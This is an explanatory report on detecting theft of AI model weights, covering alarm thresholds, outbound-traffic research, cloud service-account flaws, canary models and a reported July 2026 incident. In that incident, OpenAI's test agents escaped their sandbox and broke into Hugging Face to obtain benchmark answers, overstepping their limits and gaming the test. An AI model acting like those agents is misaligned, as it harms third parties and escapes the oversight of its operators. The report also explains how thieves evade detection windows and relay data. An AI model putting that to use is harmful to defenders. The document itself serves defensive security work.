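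Outbound volume would be a poor alarm without evidence of the download. Splunk's *High Volume of Bytes Out to Url* adds up the bytes sent to web addresses once an hour. By default, it produces only a "risk event" for analysts to combine with others, not a full alert. Cisco Talos' *Everyday tools, extraordinary crimes* found that when thieves move data with ordinary software such as cloud command-line tools, the long encrypted connections closely resemble a backup. It concludes that reliable detection needs records from the machine, the network and the cloud service together.

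### When one job causes both signals

A harmless download and a harmless rise in traffic often have the same cause, but the calculation treats them as coincidences. Suppose a team at Larkfield copies the model to a data centre in another region so that customers there get faster answers. Its script downloads all 160 files to a staging machine and then sends them across the company's boundary. Every run produces a download alert and an 800 GB rise in outbound traffic within the hour.

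If *c* is the share of harmless download alerts that come from jobs like this, then

false linked alerts = 6,000 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ 200]

When *c* is zero, the answer is 30. At 1% it rises to 90, and precision falls to 0.9%. At 10% it reaches 627 and precision is 0.13%. The join then improves on the download alarm less than eightfold, so a few badly documented jobs can undo most of the benefit.

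Jobs unrelated to the model also increase outbound traffic. Splunk lists cloud backups, file synchronisation, software updates and developers' build deployments among the harmless causes of large outbound transfers, and suggests checking who the user is and whether a task was due at that time. Nightly backups are especially troublesome because they run when an unexplained download looks most suspicious.

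The remedy is to schedule each replication job and exempt it narrowly. The exemption should name the machine, the destination, the hours and the expected volume. If 1.6 TB leaves during a job that normally sends 800 GB, the extra 800 GB needs an explanation. Exempting a whole cloud provider is much riskier, because it also exempts traffic to any storage an attacker rents from that provider. Cisco Talos reports that many network detections make this broader exemption to reduce noise.

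### Where the link breaks

Any part of the match can fail, and the account is the weakest part when many people or programs share it. Larkfield's deployment account makes 2,000 copies a day, so its name in a log doesn't show who or what made a particular copy. The identity log can still link a read to a program if every program gets its own short-lived credential and the file-store log records which credential made each read. If six engineers share one password, their logins look identical in the identity log, and Larkfield would have to search the login records of the machines they were working on.

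A proxy makes connections on behalf of other machines, and address translation lets many machines share one public address. A sensor on the outer side of a proxy or a device translating addresses attributes all the traffic to that device rather than to the machine that sent it. Sensor placement mattered in *Data Exfiltration Detection on Network Metadata with Autoencoders*, a 2023 paper from the Netherlands discussed below.

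The Dutch researchers put their sensor on the inner side of the proxy, where it could record the workstations' real addresses. Larkfield can do the same, or it can use the proxy's access log, which normally lists the requesting machine, the destination and the bytes for each connection. If a device translates addresses, its translation log matches each public address and port to an internal machine at a given moment. The device reuses ports quickly, so investigators can attribute the transfer to the wrong machine if a clock is off by a few minutes.

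A thief can also pass the files to another machine inside the company and send them out from there, so the research machine shows no rise in outbound traffic. Larkfield can still link the access to the outbound traffic if it collects flow records between its own machines as well as at the network boundary. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on a network of more than 1,000 machines. They sent data from five machines under their control to one of the organisation's web servers, which stood in for the thief's staging point. Their score for each machine rose with unusual jumps in bytes, packets and connection time, and fell if the machine was also contacting many new partners, as file-sharing software does. For transfers of 100 MB to 1 GB, the sending machine was always among the ten most suspicious. For transfers of 10 to 50 MB, it was among the ten in 92% of cases.

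Those results would not carry over directly to Larkfield, where machines routinely exchange 800 GB. Following the data also lowers precision. If the research machine has sent large amounts of data to three others, the software must watch all four for a rise in outbound traffic. The chance of a coincidence then increases from 0.5% to about 2%, and the number of false linked alerts from 30 to roughly 120.

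A thief can evade the 24-hour window by waiting more than a day before sending the weights out. Larkfield could extend the window to a week, but coincidences would then produce about 207 false linked alerts over the 1,000 days, or 838 with a 30-day window. Network logs can't help while the thief waits, because there is no traffic to record. File-activity records on the research machine are more useful because they can show whether the copy is still on the disk. Larkfield can then keep watching that machine until someone deletes the weights, and stop watching the others after a day.

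A copy made inside the cloud provider never crosses Larkfield's network edge, so it doesn't appear in the flow records or the payload count. Only the storage service's audit log can reveal it. A thief might instead take a snapshot of the research machine's disk and share it with an outside account. The provider records this in its log of administrative changes, so a team watching only file reads would miss it.

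### Research on outbound volume

Encryption doesn't break any of these links, because it makes almost no difference to the byte count. Encrypting 800 GB of weights still produces about 800 GB of data. Encryption is a serious problem for software that inspects content, however. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration*, a 2020 review, counts it among the main obstacles to detection and cites an estimate that 32% of data exfiltration uses it.

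Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues (2016) ran the most useful test of volume for Larkfield's purposes. In *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection*, they analysed five months of flow records from a real network of about 10,000 machines, at 140 million records a day. They ranked the machines rather than setting a fixed threshold, because a few machines send far more than the rest and no single cut-off suits both groups. Analysts could then start at the top of the ranking and stop when they ran out of time.

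The analysis counted the megabytes each machine sent outside the network each day, the connections it opened and the outside addresses it contacted. The score combined the machine's distance from the average machine, its change from its own median over the previous 14 days, and how rare that kind of change was across the network. Sending more bytes to fewer addresses, for example, is unusual. Processing one day's records took less than two minutes.

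They then added artificial thefts to the real traffic. A machine that normally sent 6.4 MB a day ranked first by their score after a theft of 40 GB and second after one of 9 GB. Sorting by bytes alone ranked it third and seventh. The larger test covered 140 days, with thefts of different sizes from machines that normally sent small, moderate or large amounts. The table gives the median rank by their score, with the rank by bytes alone in brackets.

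| Amount stolen in a day | Very light sender (1st percentile) | Median sender | Heavy sender (95th percentile) | Heaviest senders (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 42.5 (353) | 117.5 (323) | 225 (129.5) | 50 (38) |
| 500 MB | 5 (54) | 17 (53.5) | 48.5 (51) | 36.5 (26.5) |
| 10 GB | 1 (5) | 2 (5) | 5 (5) | 7 (5) |

Marchetti and colleagues claimed that their method would always detect a theft of 500 MB a day, but in the table the median rank for heavy senders was 48.5. An analyst who checked 50 machines a day could therefore have missed the theft on nearly half the days, and a thief could reduce the chance of detection by using a busy machine. On the heaviest senders, plain byte counting did better at every size shown.

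All of these thefts are tiny by Larkfield's standards. Anyone sending 800 GB in a day from a quiet machine would stand out under either method. The score would help more if the thief spread the transfer over 90 days, at 8.9 GB a day. But after about a week of steady theft, most days in the 14-day window would include theft, so the median would reflect the theft and the machine would no longer seem to have changed. Its distance from the average machine would still raise its score.

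Larkfield could also replace the 100 GB threshold in the join with a place in the day's top 50. Fifty machines out of 10,000 is 1 in 200, the rate it assumed for coincidences, so it could expect about the same 30 false linked alerts if machines that download models were no likelier than others to be in the top 50. They probably are likelier, which would raise the number of false alerts.

Later work uses the timing of traffic as well as its quantity. Powell (2019), in *Malicious Overtones*, trained software on the normal pattern of bytes in and out of a single machine and tested it with simulated thefts lasting from minutes to weeks. False positives stayed below 2%. The method worked well on a workstation but poorly on a web server, whose ordinary traffic looks like exfiltration. Even at 2%, false alarms add up, because the software judges the traffic to each outside system separately. The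 machine in the Modena test contacted about 186 outside addresses on a normal day, so a 2% rate would produce three or four false alarms a day from that machine.

The Dutch system had a similar difficulty. It combines successive connections between the same two machines, which raised its detection of data hidden in internet name lookups from under 19% to about 70% of sessions. At its strictest setting it accepts one false alarm per 1,000 connections, which would mean more than 600 false alarms for the 627,797 connections in a single day of its training data. It caught only the largest of its test uploads to Google Drive, a 10 MB file. Results like these tend to get worse outside the laboratory. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, performance drops substantially when researchers train on earlier traffic and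 test on later traffic, switch to another network's data or use realistic base rates.

### The analyst's order of checks

At 03:25 Larkfield's analyst has a linked alert with perhaps a 2.6% chance of being real, and 7.5 GB is leaving every minute. Another 150 GB would leave during a twenty-minute check. Larkfield therefore lets the software suspend the research machine's outbound traffic as soon as the linked alert fires. This causes about one needless interruption a month, compared with six a day if the download alarm alone triggered the suspension, and the interrupted job can usually resume in the morning.

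The analyst starts with the approval record, because it is quick to check and settles most cases. The approval must cover the account, model version, machine and night in question, and it must allow the model to leave the company. Permission to run an experiment isn't enough. If there is no approval, the analyst phones the engineer, since a thief with access to the account may also be reading its messages. If approvals explained 99% of the false linked alerts, only 0.3 false alerts would remain in 1,000 days, compared with 0.8 thefts, and precision would be about 73%. That figure assumes that the thief has no approval and that teams who skip the paperwork are no more likely than others to send models elsewhere.

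In this case the analyst finds no approval and the engineer doesn't answer, so the analyst turns to the destination. OPSWAT's *Data Exfiltration Investigation*, a security company's guide for analysts, starts from an internal machine that sends far more data to an outside address than it receives back. This traffic fits that pattern, but so would any backup. The address belongs to a large cloud provider, and nobody at Larkfield has used it before. That is also weak evidence, because on one day in the Modena network about 2 million outside addresses received only a single connection. The analyst needs to know who owns the storage bucket and whether this account normally uses it. The proxy log may contain the bucket's name. If not, the research machine's records may show which program opened the connection and with what command. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and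 Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) pairs the same two sources, a machine's connection log and flow records, to find transfers that a thief has cut into small, regular pieces.

The bucket turns out not to be Larkfield's, so the analyst works out how much of the model has been taken. The file-store log shows that all 160 files reached the research machine, and the flow records show that about 115 GB left it before the suspension, roughly a seventh of the model's size. Because the traffic is encrypted, the analyst can't tell which files it contained. The thief may still have more than a useless fragment, because someone could have shrunk the weights before sending them. Converted or compressed files on the machine's disk would be evidence of this.

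The analyst keeps the machine off the network but leaves it running, because switching it off would erase its memory. Changing the engineer's password may not cancel a credential that the file store has already accepted, so Larkfield revokes the credential and the open sessions as well. It also saves the logs before they expire. Trisul, which makes network-monitoring software, advises keeping the flow records and details of the applications, protocols, byte totals, and session length and frequency. Finally, the analyst searches the internal flow records for any other machine that received a large amount of data from this one after 02:04, and suspends that machine's outbound traffic too.

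## Vertex AI in 2024: models copied through a trusted service account

The account in Larkfield's investigation belonged to an engineer who rarely downloaded much. A thief may be harder to detect when using an account that reads models all day. In November 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak*. *ModeLeak* describes how two researchers, named by The Hacker News (2024) as Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty, used such an account to copy models from Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and deploying models. They attacked only their own test environment, and Google had fixed both flaws they used by the time *ModeLeak* was published.

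### What the researchers could reach

Google Cloud groups files, machines and permissions into projects. A Vertex AI customer's model registry is in the customer's own project. When the customer deploys a model, Vertex AI copies it into a Google-owned "tenant project" and runs it there to handle requests.

The first flaw involved the custom jobs that customers use to train and tune models. These jobs run the customer's code under a service account that Google manages. By default, this account could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project and read the project's database tables, so anyone with permission to start a job gained the same access.

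The second flaw exposed the models themselves. The researchers altered a model so that it would give them control of the machine it ran on, then deployed it. In a real attack, a data scientist might unknowingly deploy such a model from a public repository. The deployed model let the researchers act as a service account called custom-online-prediction. Their attempts to create, update or delete things with this account all failed, but it could read the files of every other model deployed in the project, including other teams' models, and the researchers copied them.

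The copied files included fine-tuning adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a base model's behavior without changing its own weights. The export button for tuned language models was greyed out in Google's console, but the account could read the storage that held the adapters. Unit 42 also mentioned exporting language models, but adapters are the only language-model weights it described in any detail.

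An adapter is of little use without the base model it was trained on. If that model is open-weight, a thief can download it for free and have a complete copy of the fine-tuned model, but a thief who takes an adapter for one of Google's closed models has only the adapter. Unit 42 warned that adapters might also expose sensitive information from the fine-tuning data, though it didn't demonstrate this.

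### The same account in 2026

Unit 42 did not say what Google changed in 2024, but in 2026 the custom-online-prediction account could still, or once again, read other deployments' model files. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* reported a flaw in Google's software development kit for Vertex AI that let an outsider divert a customer's model upload and replace the file with a poisoned one. Once the customer deployed the poisoned model, the researchers obtained a credential for the custom-online-prediction account and used it to read files from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights.

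Google fixed the upload flaw in two steps, on 31 March and 15 April 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) noted that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks using the flaw. Both fixes concern where uploads go, and Unit 42 mentioned no change to what the account may read, so an attacker who got into a serving machine another way might still be able to read the same files.

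Researchers have found default identities with excessive permissions on the other large clouds too. In May 2025, Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* showed that the quick setup for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, created a role that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's account. A poisoned model from Hugging Face could use that role as soon as SageMaker loaded it. AWS narrowed the default and emailed affected customers, who had to correct their existing roles themselves. In April 2026, Unit 42 found that an Amazon toolkit for deploying AI agents also created roles with account-wide privileges.

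Cloud providers don't always regard such access as a flaw. Orca Security reported in July 2025 that anyone who could write to the storage behind Azure Machine Learning could run code with the permissions of the machine that executed it. Microsoft said this was intended, but changed the service so that altering the stored scripts no longer affects jobs already scheduled. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that a user with only viewing rights could take over a Vertex AI service account and use it to read and write storage. Google told them the service was working as intended. In March 2026, Unit 42 reported in *Double Agents* that the default account for AI agents on Vertex AI could read every bucket in the customer's project. Google rewrote its documentation and recommended that customers use their own account instead.

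All of these cases come from research, and none was a theft by criminals. Only the two Vertex AI studies of deployed models involved copying other models' files. In the other cases, what a thief could take would depend on what the customer kept in its buckets, and many companies keep weights there.

### Why the account's baseline shows little

According to Google Cloud, the default prediction account has permission to read model files, and customers shouldn't rely on it for anything else. (Google's documentation now calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.) A baseline for this account therefore consists of model file reads, and because deployments share the account, it may already include every model in the tenant project. If the machine serving model A reads model B, the account, request type and file can all match the baseline. The combination of machine and model is new, but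 a per-account baseline doesn't record it.

Google Cloud records data reads in the project that holds the data, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. The copied models were in Google's tenant project, so the customer would probably have had no record of the reads on which to base an alert. Google was better placed to detect them. With the custom-job flaw, however, the data was in the customer's own project, so logging could have recorded the access if it was enabled.

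### Adapters and size thresholds

Adapters are small because they don't store a separate change for every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the change to a table of *d* × *d* weights is the product of two thin tables, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *d*. The adapter stores only the thin tables, so

adapter size ÷ size of the original table = 2*dr* ÷ *d*² = 2*r* ÷ *d*

if both use the same number of bits per weight. With *d* = 16,384 and *r* = 8, the adapter is 1,024 times smaller than the table. If it covers only a quarter of the model's weights, it is about 4,000 times smaller than the whole model. For Larkfield's 800 GB model, that means an adapter of about 200 MB. Unit 42 gave no sizes for the adapters it copied, and Google's may use another method.

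A thief could take 499 such adapters in a day without reaching Larkfield's 100 GB threshold. One adapter leaves the network in under two seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and it would add only a tenth to the 2 GB that Larkfield's research machine normally sends out each day. RAND's advice to plan for a theft of a tenth of the model doesn't help either, since an adapter is hundreds of times smaller than that.

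Larkfield could set a separate threshold for each adapter, as it does for its smaller models. For a 200 MB adapter, an alarm set at an eighth of the file size would fire at 25 MB. This works tolerably for people, because 200 MB is more than 18 standard deviations above the daily average of the engineer who normally receives 15 MB. It doesn't help with a service account that loads adapters all day, and if researchers regularly exchange adapters, the lower threshold will produce many more false alerts.

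### Signals that do not depend on volume

A simple rule compares the service account's project with the model's. An account from a test project that reads a production model should trigger an alert, whether it downloads 800 GB or 200 MB. The rule should produce few false alerts in a company that keeps test and production projects separate. But it would probably have missed the copying on Vertex AI, because the account was in the same tenant project as the other teams' deployed models.

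It is safer to give each deployed model its own account and alert when that account reads any other model. Google Cloud customers can attach their own accounts to deployed models, up to 20 per project, region and service. If each account can read only one model, an attempt to read another fails, and the refusal is useful evidence. Google's logs keep a service account's name in such a refusal, though they may hide a person's. Larger customers will run out of accounts and have to share some between models, which makes reads by those models ambiguous again.

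Programs can also attach custom labels to their Google storage requests, and these labels appear in the audit log. Larkfield's deployment system could label every read with the number of a scheduled job, which would make an unlabelled read suspicious. A thief who had watched the system could forge the labels unless Larkfield also checked each number against the schedule.

An intruder usually has to look around before copying anything. In 2024 the researchers tested what their account was allowed to do, listed other resources and tried many actions that failed. A machine that serves one model has little reason to do any of this. Google Cloud now lists alerts for an AI agent that investigates its own service account or receives too many refusals, but these don't cover machines that serve ordinary models. None of its listed AI alerts is named for copying model files. A more general alert, described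 in Google Cloud's *Persistence*, fires when an account performs administrative activity that is new or unusual for its recent history. Reading another model file would not trigger it. Another alert covers unusual impersonation of a service account but relies on data-read logs, which may be switched off.

A new destination is stronger evidence here than in Larkfield's investigation, where the research machine might have had many reasons to contact a new address. A serving machine normally answers requests and fetches its own model. In both Unit 42 studies of poisoned models, it also connected to a computer that the researchers controlled. A list of permitted destinations would have exposed that connection before any weights moved, although on a managed platform the customer may depend on the provider to enforce one. The destination was even clearer evidence in the diverted upload of 2026,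 when the customer's own software sent the model to a stranger's bucket. There was no download from the registry to measure, and the transfer was abnormal only in who owned the bucket.

A request's source address can also reveal a stolen credential. Google Cloud replaces the address with the word "private" when one of its own services calls another inside its network, but records a public address for a caller on the internet. If an account that has always appeared as "private" starts to show a public address, somebody may be using its credential elsewhere. Some Google-managed machines normally appear under public addresses, so the alert should fire only on unfamiliar ones. A thief who stays on the serving machine can avoid triggering it.

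### Canary models

A canary model is a decoy that nobody has a reason to open, so any access to it raises an alert. Several AI developers, including Anthropic, use decoys of some kind. *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a design from NVIDIA's security team in which loading the model raises the alert.

The design depends on Pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions which run when a program opens the file. Attackers exploit this to hide malicious code in models, as the researchers did in the 2026 study. NVIDIA put the same property to defensive use:

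1. A security engineer obtains a unique internet hostname from an alert service. NVIDIA used one from the company Thinkst.
2. A script adds an instruction to a model file that makes any computer loading it look up that hostname. The model otherwise works as before.
3. The engineer stores the file under a tempting name where authorised users are unlikely to touch it.
4. When someone loads the file, the lookup reaches the alert service, which notifies the company.

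The alert doesn't depend on the size of the file or on which account took it. It can arrive even if the thief loads the model on a computer outside the company's network, where the company has no logs.

But copying the file doesn't trigger an alert. A thief could take the decoy along with every real model and load it months later or never. Loading it on a computer without internet access would also produce no alert, and a careful thief could scan the file for executable instructions before loading it. NVIDIA itself prefers safetensors, a format that can't support this kind of canary because it holds weights without executable code. A lone Pickle file might look like a trap in a registry that has otherwise moved to safetensors.

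The file-store log offers a way to catch the copying itself. Larkfield could place a decoy in any format and alert on every read of its weights. Suppose backup software or an inventory scan reads it three times in 1,000 days, and half of thieves take it. With one theft in that period, as before,

precision = 0.5 ÷ (3 + 0.5) ≈ 14%

compared with 2.6% for the join with outbound traffic. These numbers are invented, and NVIDIA published no trial to replace them, only the general claim that well-placed canaries have few false positives. The decoy would still miss half of the thefts. Those would tend to be the best-informed ones, since an insider who knows which model to take has no reason to open anything else.

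A decoy's placement matters just as much on a managed platform. In 2024, the researchers copied deployed models from Google's tenant project, so they would not have copied a decoy that sat unused in the customer's registry. The customer would have had to deploy the decoy and pay for a machine to serve it. Even then, Google's project would have held the record of the read, so the customer would have needed a decoy that sends an alert when it is loaded.

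## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Unit 42 attacked only its own test environment, so no defender was trying to catch it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest public model registry, to get the answers to the test. They copied credentials, source code and private benchmark files, but neither company reported a theft of proprietary weights. Still, the agents held administrator-level access inside the registry for more than a day, and download size and outbound traffic are supposed to help expose that kind of intruder.

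### From OpenAI's test to Hugging Face's systems

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was an unreleased research model that carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal store called Artifactory, and they escaped the sandbox by exploiting flaws in it.

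Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's incident report, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they used the message board to coordinate the attack, and put the number of agents at roughly 1,200. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research. Neither organisation took payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 in free credits for running models.

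The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to upload a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's machines disclosed private files when they processed the dataset, and later ran the agents' commands. The agents then collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. By OpenAI's count, its agents had run code on 41 dataset-processing workers.

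| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts launching the test runs involved |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
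| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Published accounts give different starting dates because they start from different events. The outside investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, a scope set by OpenAI (METR, 2026). Agents first took control of Artifactory on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's summary starts with internet access on 8 July. The first action that Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California, so time zones may explain part of the difference.

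The reported durations also differ. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face corrected its wording to separate a campaign of about four and a half days from the two and a half days of activity inside its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July.

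### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze, gives daily totals. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, so the count is a poor guide to the damage.

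Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also reached Hugging Face's own material. According to OpenAI's report, this included four private code repositories, limited extracts from an internal database, and credentials for cloud services, Hugging Face's private network and its messaging platform.

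Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Copying a public model's weights is not theft, so the later statement about the five datasets is more relevant to weight theft. It implies that the agents did not open customers' private models.

### What raised the alarm

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security signals, and it said in its disclosure that correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. The disclosure does not name the signals, so readers cannot tell whether they included outbound traffic.

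According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of the security system produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a severity, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. This is consistent with Hugging Face's statement if the correlation worked but came late. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, concluded that correlation caught the intruders when single anomalies would have been lost in the noise. This is a vendor's interpretation that closely follows Hugging Face's statement and adds no new evidence.

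Hugging Face did not state in its disclosure exactly when it detected the intrusion. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had done so "earlier this week", and it had cut the agents' access by Monday afternoon. It therefore probably detected the intrusion on Monday, about two days after the agents entered on Saturday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay, though Hugging Face does not say so in the disclosure.

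OpenAI took longer. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning the network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it. Staff took Artifactory offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

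A third alert, on 19 July, was for unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI warned Hugging Face the next day and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. This was twelve days after the agents reached the internet and a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

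### The logs behind the reconstruction

Much of Hugging Face's timeline comes from logs in a third party's code sandbox, which the agents had taken over and used to launch the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the agents' actions from these logs. At least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so its production logs alone could not have contained the whole campaign. Another victim might not have a similar sandbox to examine.

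Even with the logs, much of the content was hard to read because the agents had compressed, scrambled and split it. According to noze, a plain search recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found four times as many after reproducing the scrambling key. Hugging Face used language models for this work and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

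A third set of evidence came from the security company HiddenLayer, whose monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored stolen files and their own tools. Its report, published by SC Media as *Dead drops in public*, catalogues 544 objects that the agents uploaded over eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them.

According to noze's summary, flow records rule out bulk extraction from the internal database that the agents read. This use of byte counts is valuable apart from alarms, because a company that knows how little data left a machine can tell its customers what the intruder did not take. But byte counts can't rule out small extracts, and OpenAI confirms that the agents' software uploaded some limited results from that database.

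### Whether a size alarm could have fired

OpenAI's report gives the sizes of two stolen files, a 16 MB archive and a 731 MB file, both containing private CyberGym material. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention an alarm on download size, so the comparison below is an inference that applies Larkfield's invented thresholds to OpenAI's figures.

The agents downloaded the 731 MB file twice, once from an outside cloud machine and once through Artifactory. Those downloads and the archive total 1.48 GB, about 1.5% of Larkfield's 100 GB threshold. Neither file would have set off the simpler alarm, which triggers on any response above 1 GB. The agents encrypted the archive and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public dataset. Each part would have been about 3.2 MB, a third of what a Larkfield employee downloads while browsing the catalogue.

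OpenAI does not give sizes for the code repositories, the dataset rows or the credentials. A credential is usually a short string, so even thousands of them take up very little space. Code repositories vary more, but even if each of the four had been 20 GB, which would be very large for source code, the total would have stayed below 100 GB. A 100 GB alarm would therefore almost certainly not have gone off. An alarm with a threshold low enough to catch the 731 MB file would have been useless across Hugging Face as a whole, because a single piece of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 19 times as large.

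Outbound traffic would probably have been little better for detecting the intrusion. The agents gained full control of a production machine on 11 July, which is the kind of privileged access that Larkfield's rule checks for, but little data needed to leave. Their software on the infected workers fetched new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day per worker. If each exchange moved 2 kB (an assumed figure), one worker would add about 35 MB of traffic a day. The ranking by Marchetti and colleagues would probably miss an increase that small on a typical machine. The regular timing would have been easier to spot than the volume, although health checks and other routine programs also make requests every few seconds.

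The traffic was also harder to spot because commands and results passed through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face workers routinely exchange data with the site, and the agents could collect the results like any other visitor. To trace the theft from end to end, an analyst would have had to notice that a worker was writing to a dataset it had no reason to use.

### Credential use and unusual destinations

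Elastic, which sells detection software, mapped the published accounts of the intrusion to its own rules. It recommends watching for four outcomes, whichever program causes them:

- a worker starts a command shell, a download tool or a decoder;
- a program collects credentials from a machine's settings or files;
- somebody uses those credentials for unusual logins, searches or reads of secrets;
- a new program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

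None of these depends on the number of bytes. Elastic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and it worked from public reports and mock data without access to Hugging Face's records. Its mapping shows which rules could apply, but not how many of the agents' actions they would have caught or how many false alerts they would have raised on an ordinary day.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence for monitoring credentials, because its successful investigation began with an alert about identity-related requests. Stolen credentials also helped the two companies discover they were investigating the same incident.

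The agents' credentials often looked valid, so checking token validity would not have caught them. They obtained a signing key that allowed them to create genuine-looking identity tokens, and noze reports that a configuration error gave one shared credential administrator rights in several clusters. Their actions were much more unusual than their credentials, because a dataset worker has little reason to read a cluster's secrets or start a container with control of the underlying machine. Such requests stand out against the worker's narrow baseline, whereas the account in the Vertex AI research read model files as part of its normal work.

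The destinations of the outbound traffic were only partly useful for detection. The agents sent data through more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests, and through sites for sharing text and files. Ordinary developers use these sites too, so a list of known malicious addresses would not have helped. An alert on any destination that a production worker had never contacted before could have fired early. But when controls blocked direct outbound traffic, the agents relayed it through an application hosted on Hugging Face. A strict list of permitted destinations would have left that route open if it included the company's own platform.

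Elastic also repeats the signs that suggested to Hugging Face's responders that the intruder was automated. The agents retried actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and left the names of benchmarks in their searches. Elastic sensibly advises using these signs as context for other alerts. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could easily remove the benchmark names.

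### Why size says less on a public registry

Larkfield could cut its false alerts to six a day because it knew who was supposed to download its model. A public registry has no such list. Anyone may download all 865 GB of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an alarm on that download would flag normal use. Many visitors also have too little history for a baseline. If strangers downloaded 1,000 full copies of the model in a day, for example, they would receive 865 TB, and the agents' 731 MB file would add less than a millionth to that.

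Outbound traffic is also a weaker sign of theft on a public registry. Larkfield's registry normally sends weights to machines inside the company, so a large transfer to an outside address needs an explanation. On a public registry, nearly every visitor's download goes to an outside address. Outsiders can also upload files, which allowed the agents to use public datasets as a relay. A private registry that accepts uploads only from staff would at least have forced them to find another relay.

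Private repositories on a public platform are an intermediate case. Few people have access to each one, so an alarm on each repository can work even though a single alarm for the whole platform can't. Such an alarm might have caught the theft of the 731 MB file. If set at an eighth of the file's size, it would have fired after about 91 MB, but it would also have fired whenever the owner downloaded the file.

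The platform's operator would struggle to judge such an alert because it may not know the customer's deployment schedule or which outside machines belong to the customer. Customers may legitimately download from an office, a laptop or another company's cloud. The customer knows these things but may not receive the logs. An alarm on private weights would work best if the platform counted the bytes and distinct files downloaded from each repository and sent the alert to the repository's owner.

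### Confirmed thefts of weights

The July intrusion shows that an intruder can do serious damage in a registry while moving less data than a single small model. Nobody reported a theft of weights that month, so the intrusion provides no estimate of how often a size alarm would catch one.

The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024, of a Meta model and a Mistral model, are closer to the subject, but in both cases the weights had already left the developer with its permission. Meta's model leaked while the company was distributing it to approved researchers. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of its model. An alarm on either developer's own registry would have recorded an authorised download.

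None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights from a company's private registry. It is uncertain whether one had happened by October 2026, because a victim may be unable to tell from its logs or may prefer not to announce the theft.

OpenAI treated the weights of its research model as a risk after the July incident, although it did not report that anyone had stolen them. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed available copies from where researchers had kept them. Both steps match RAND's advice on copies.

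## A theft that finishes before the alert: the AI 2027 scenario

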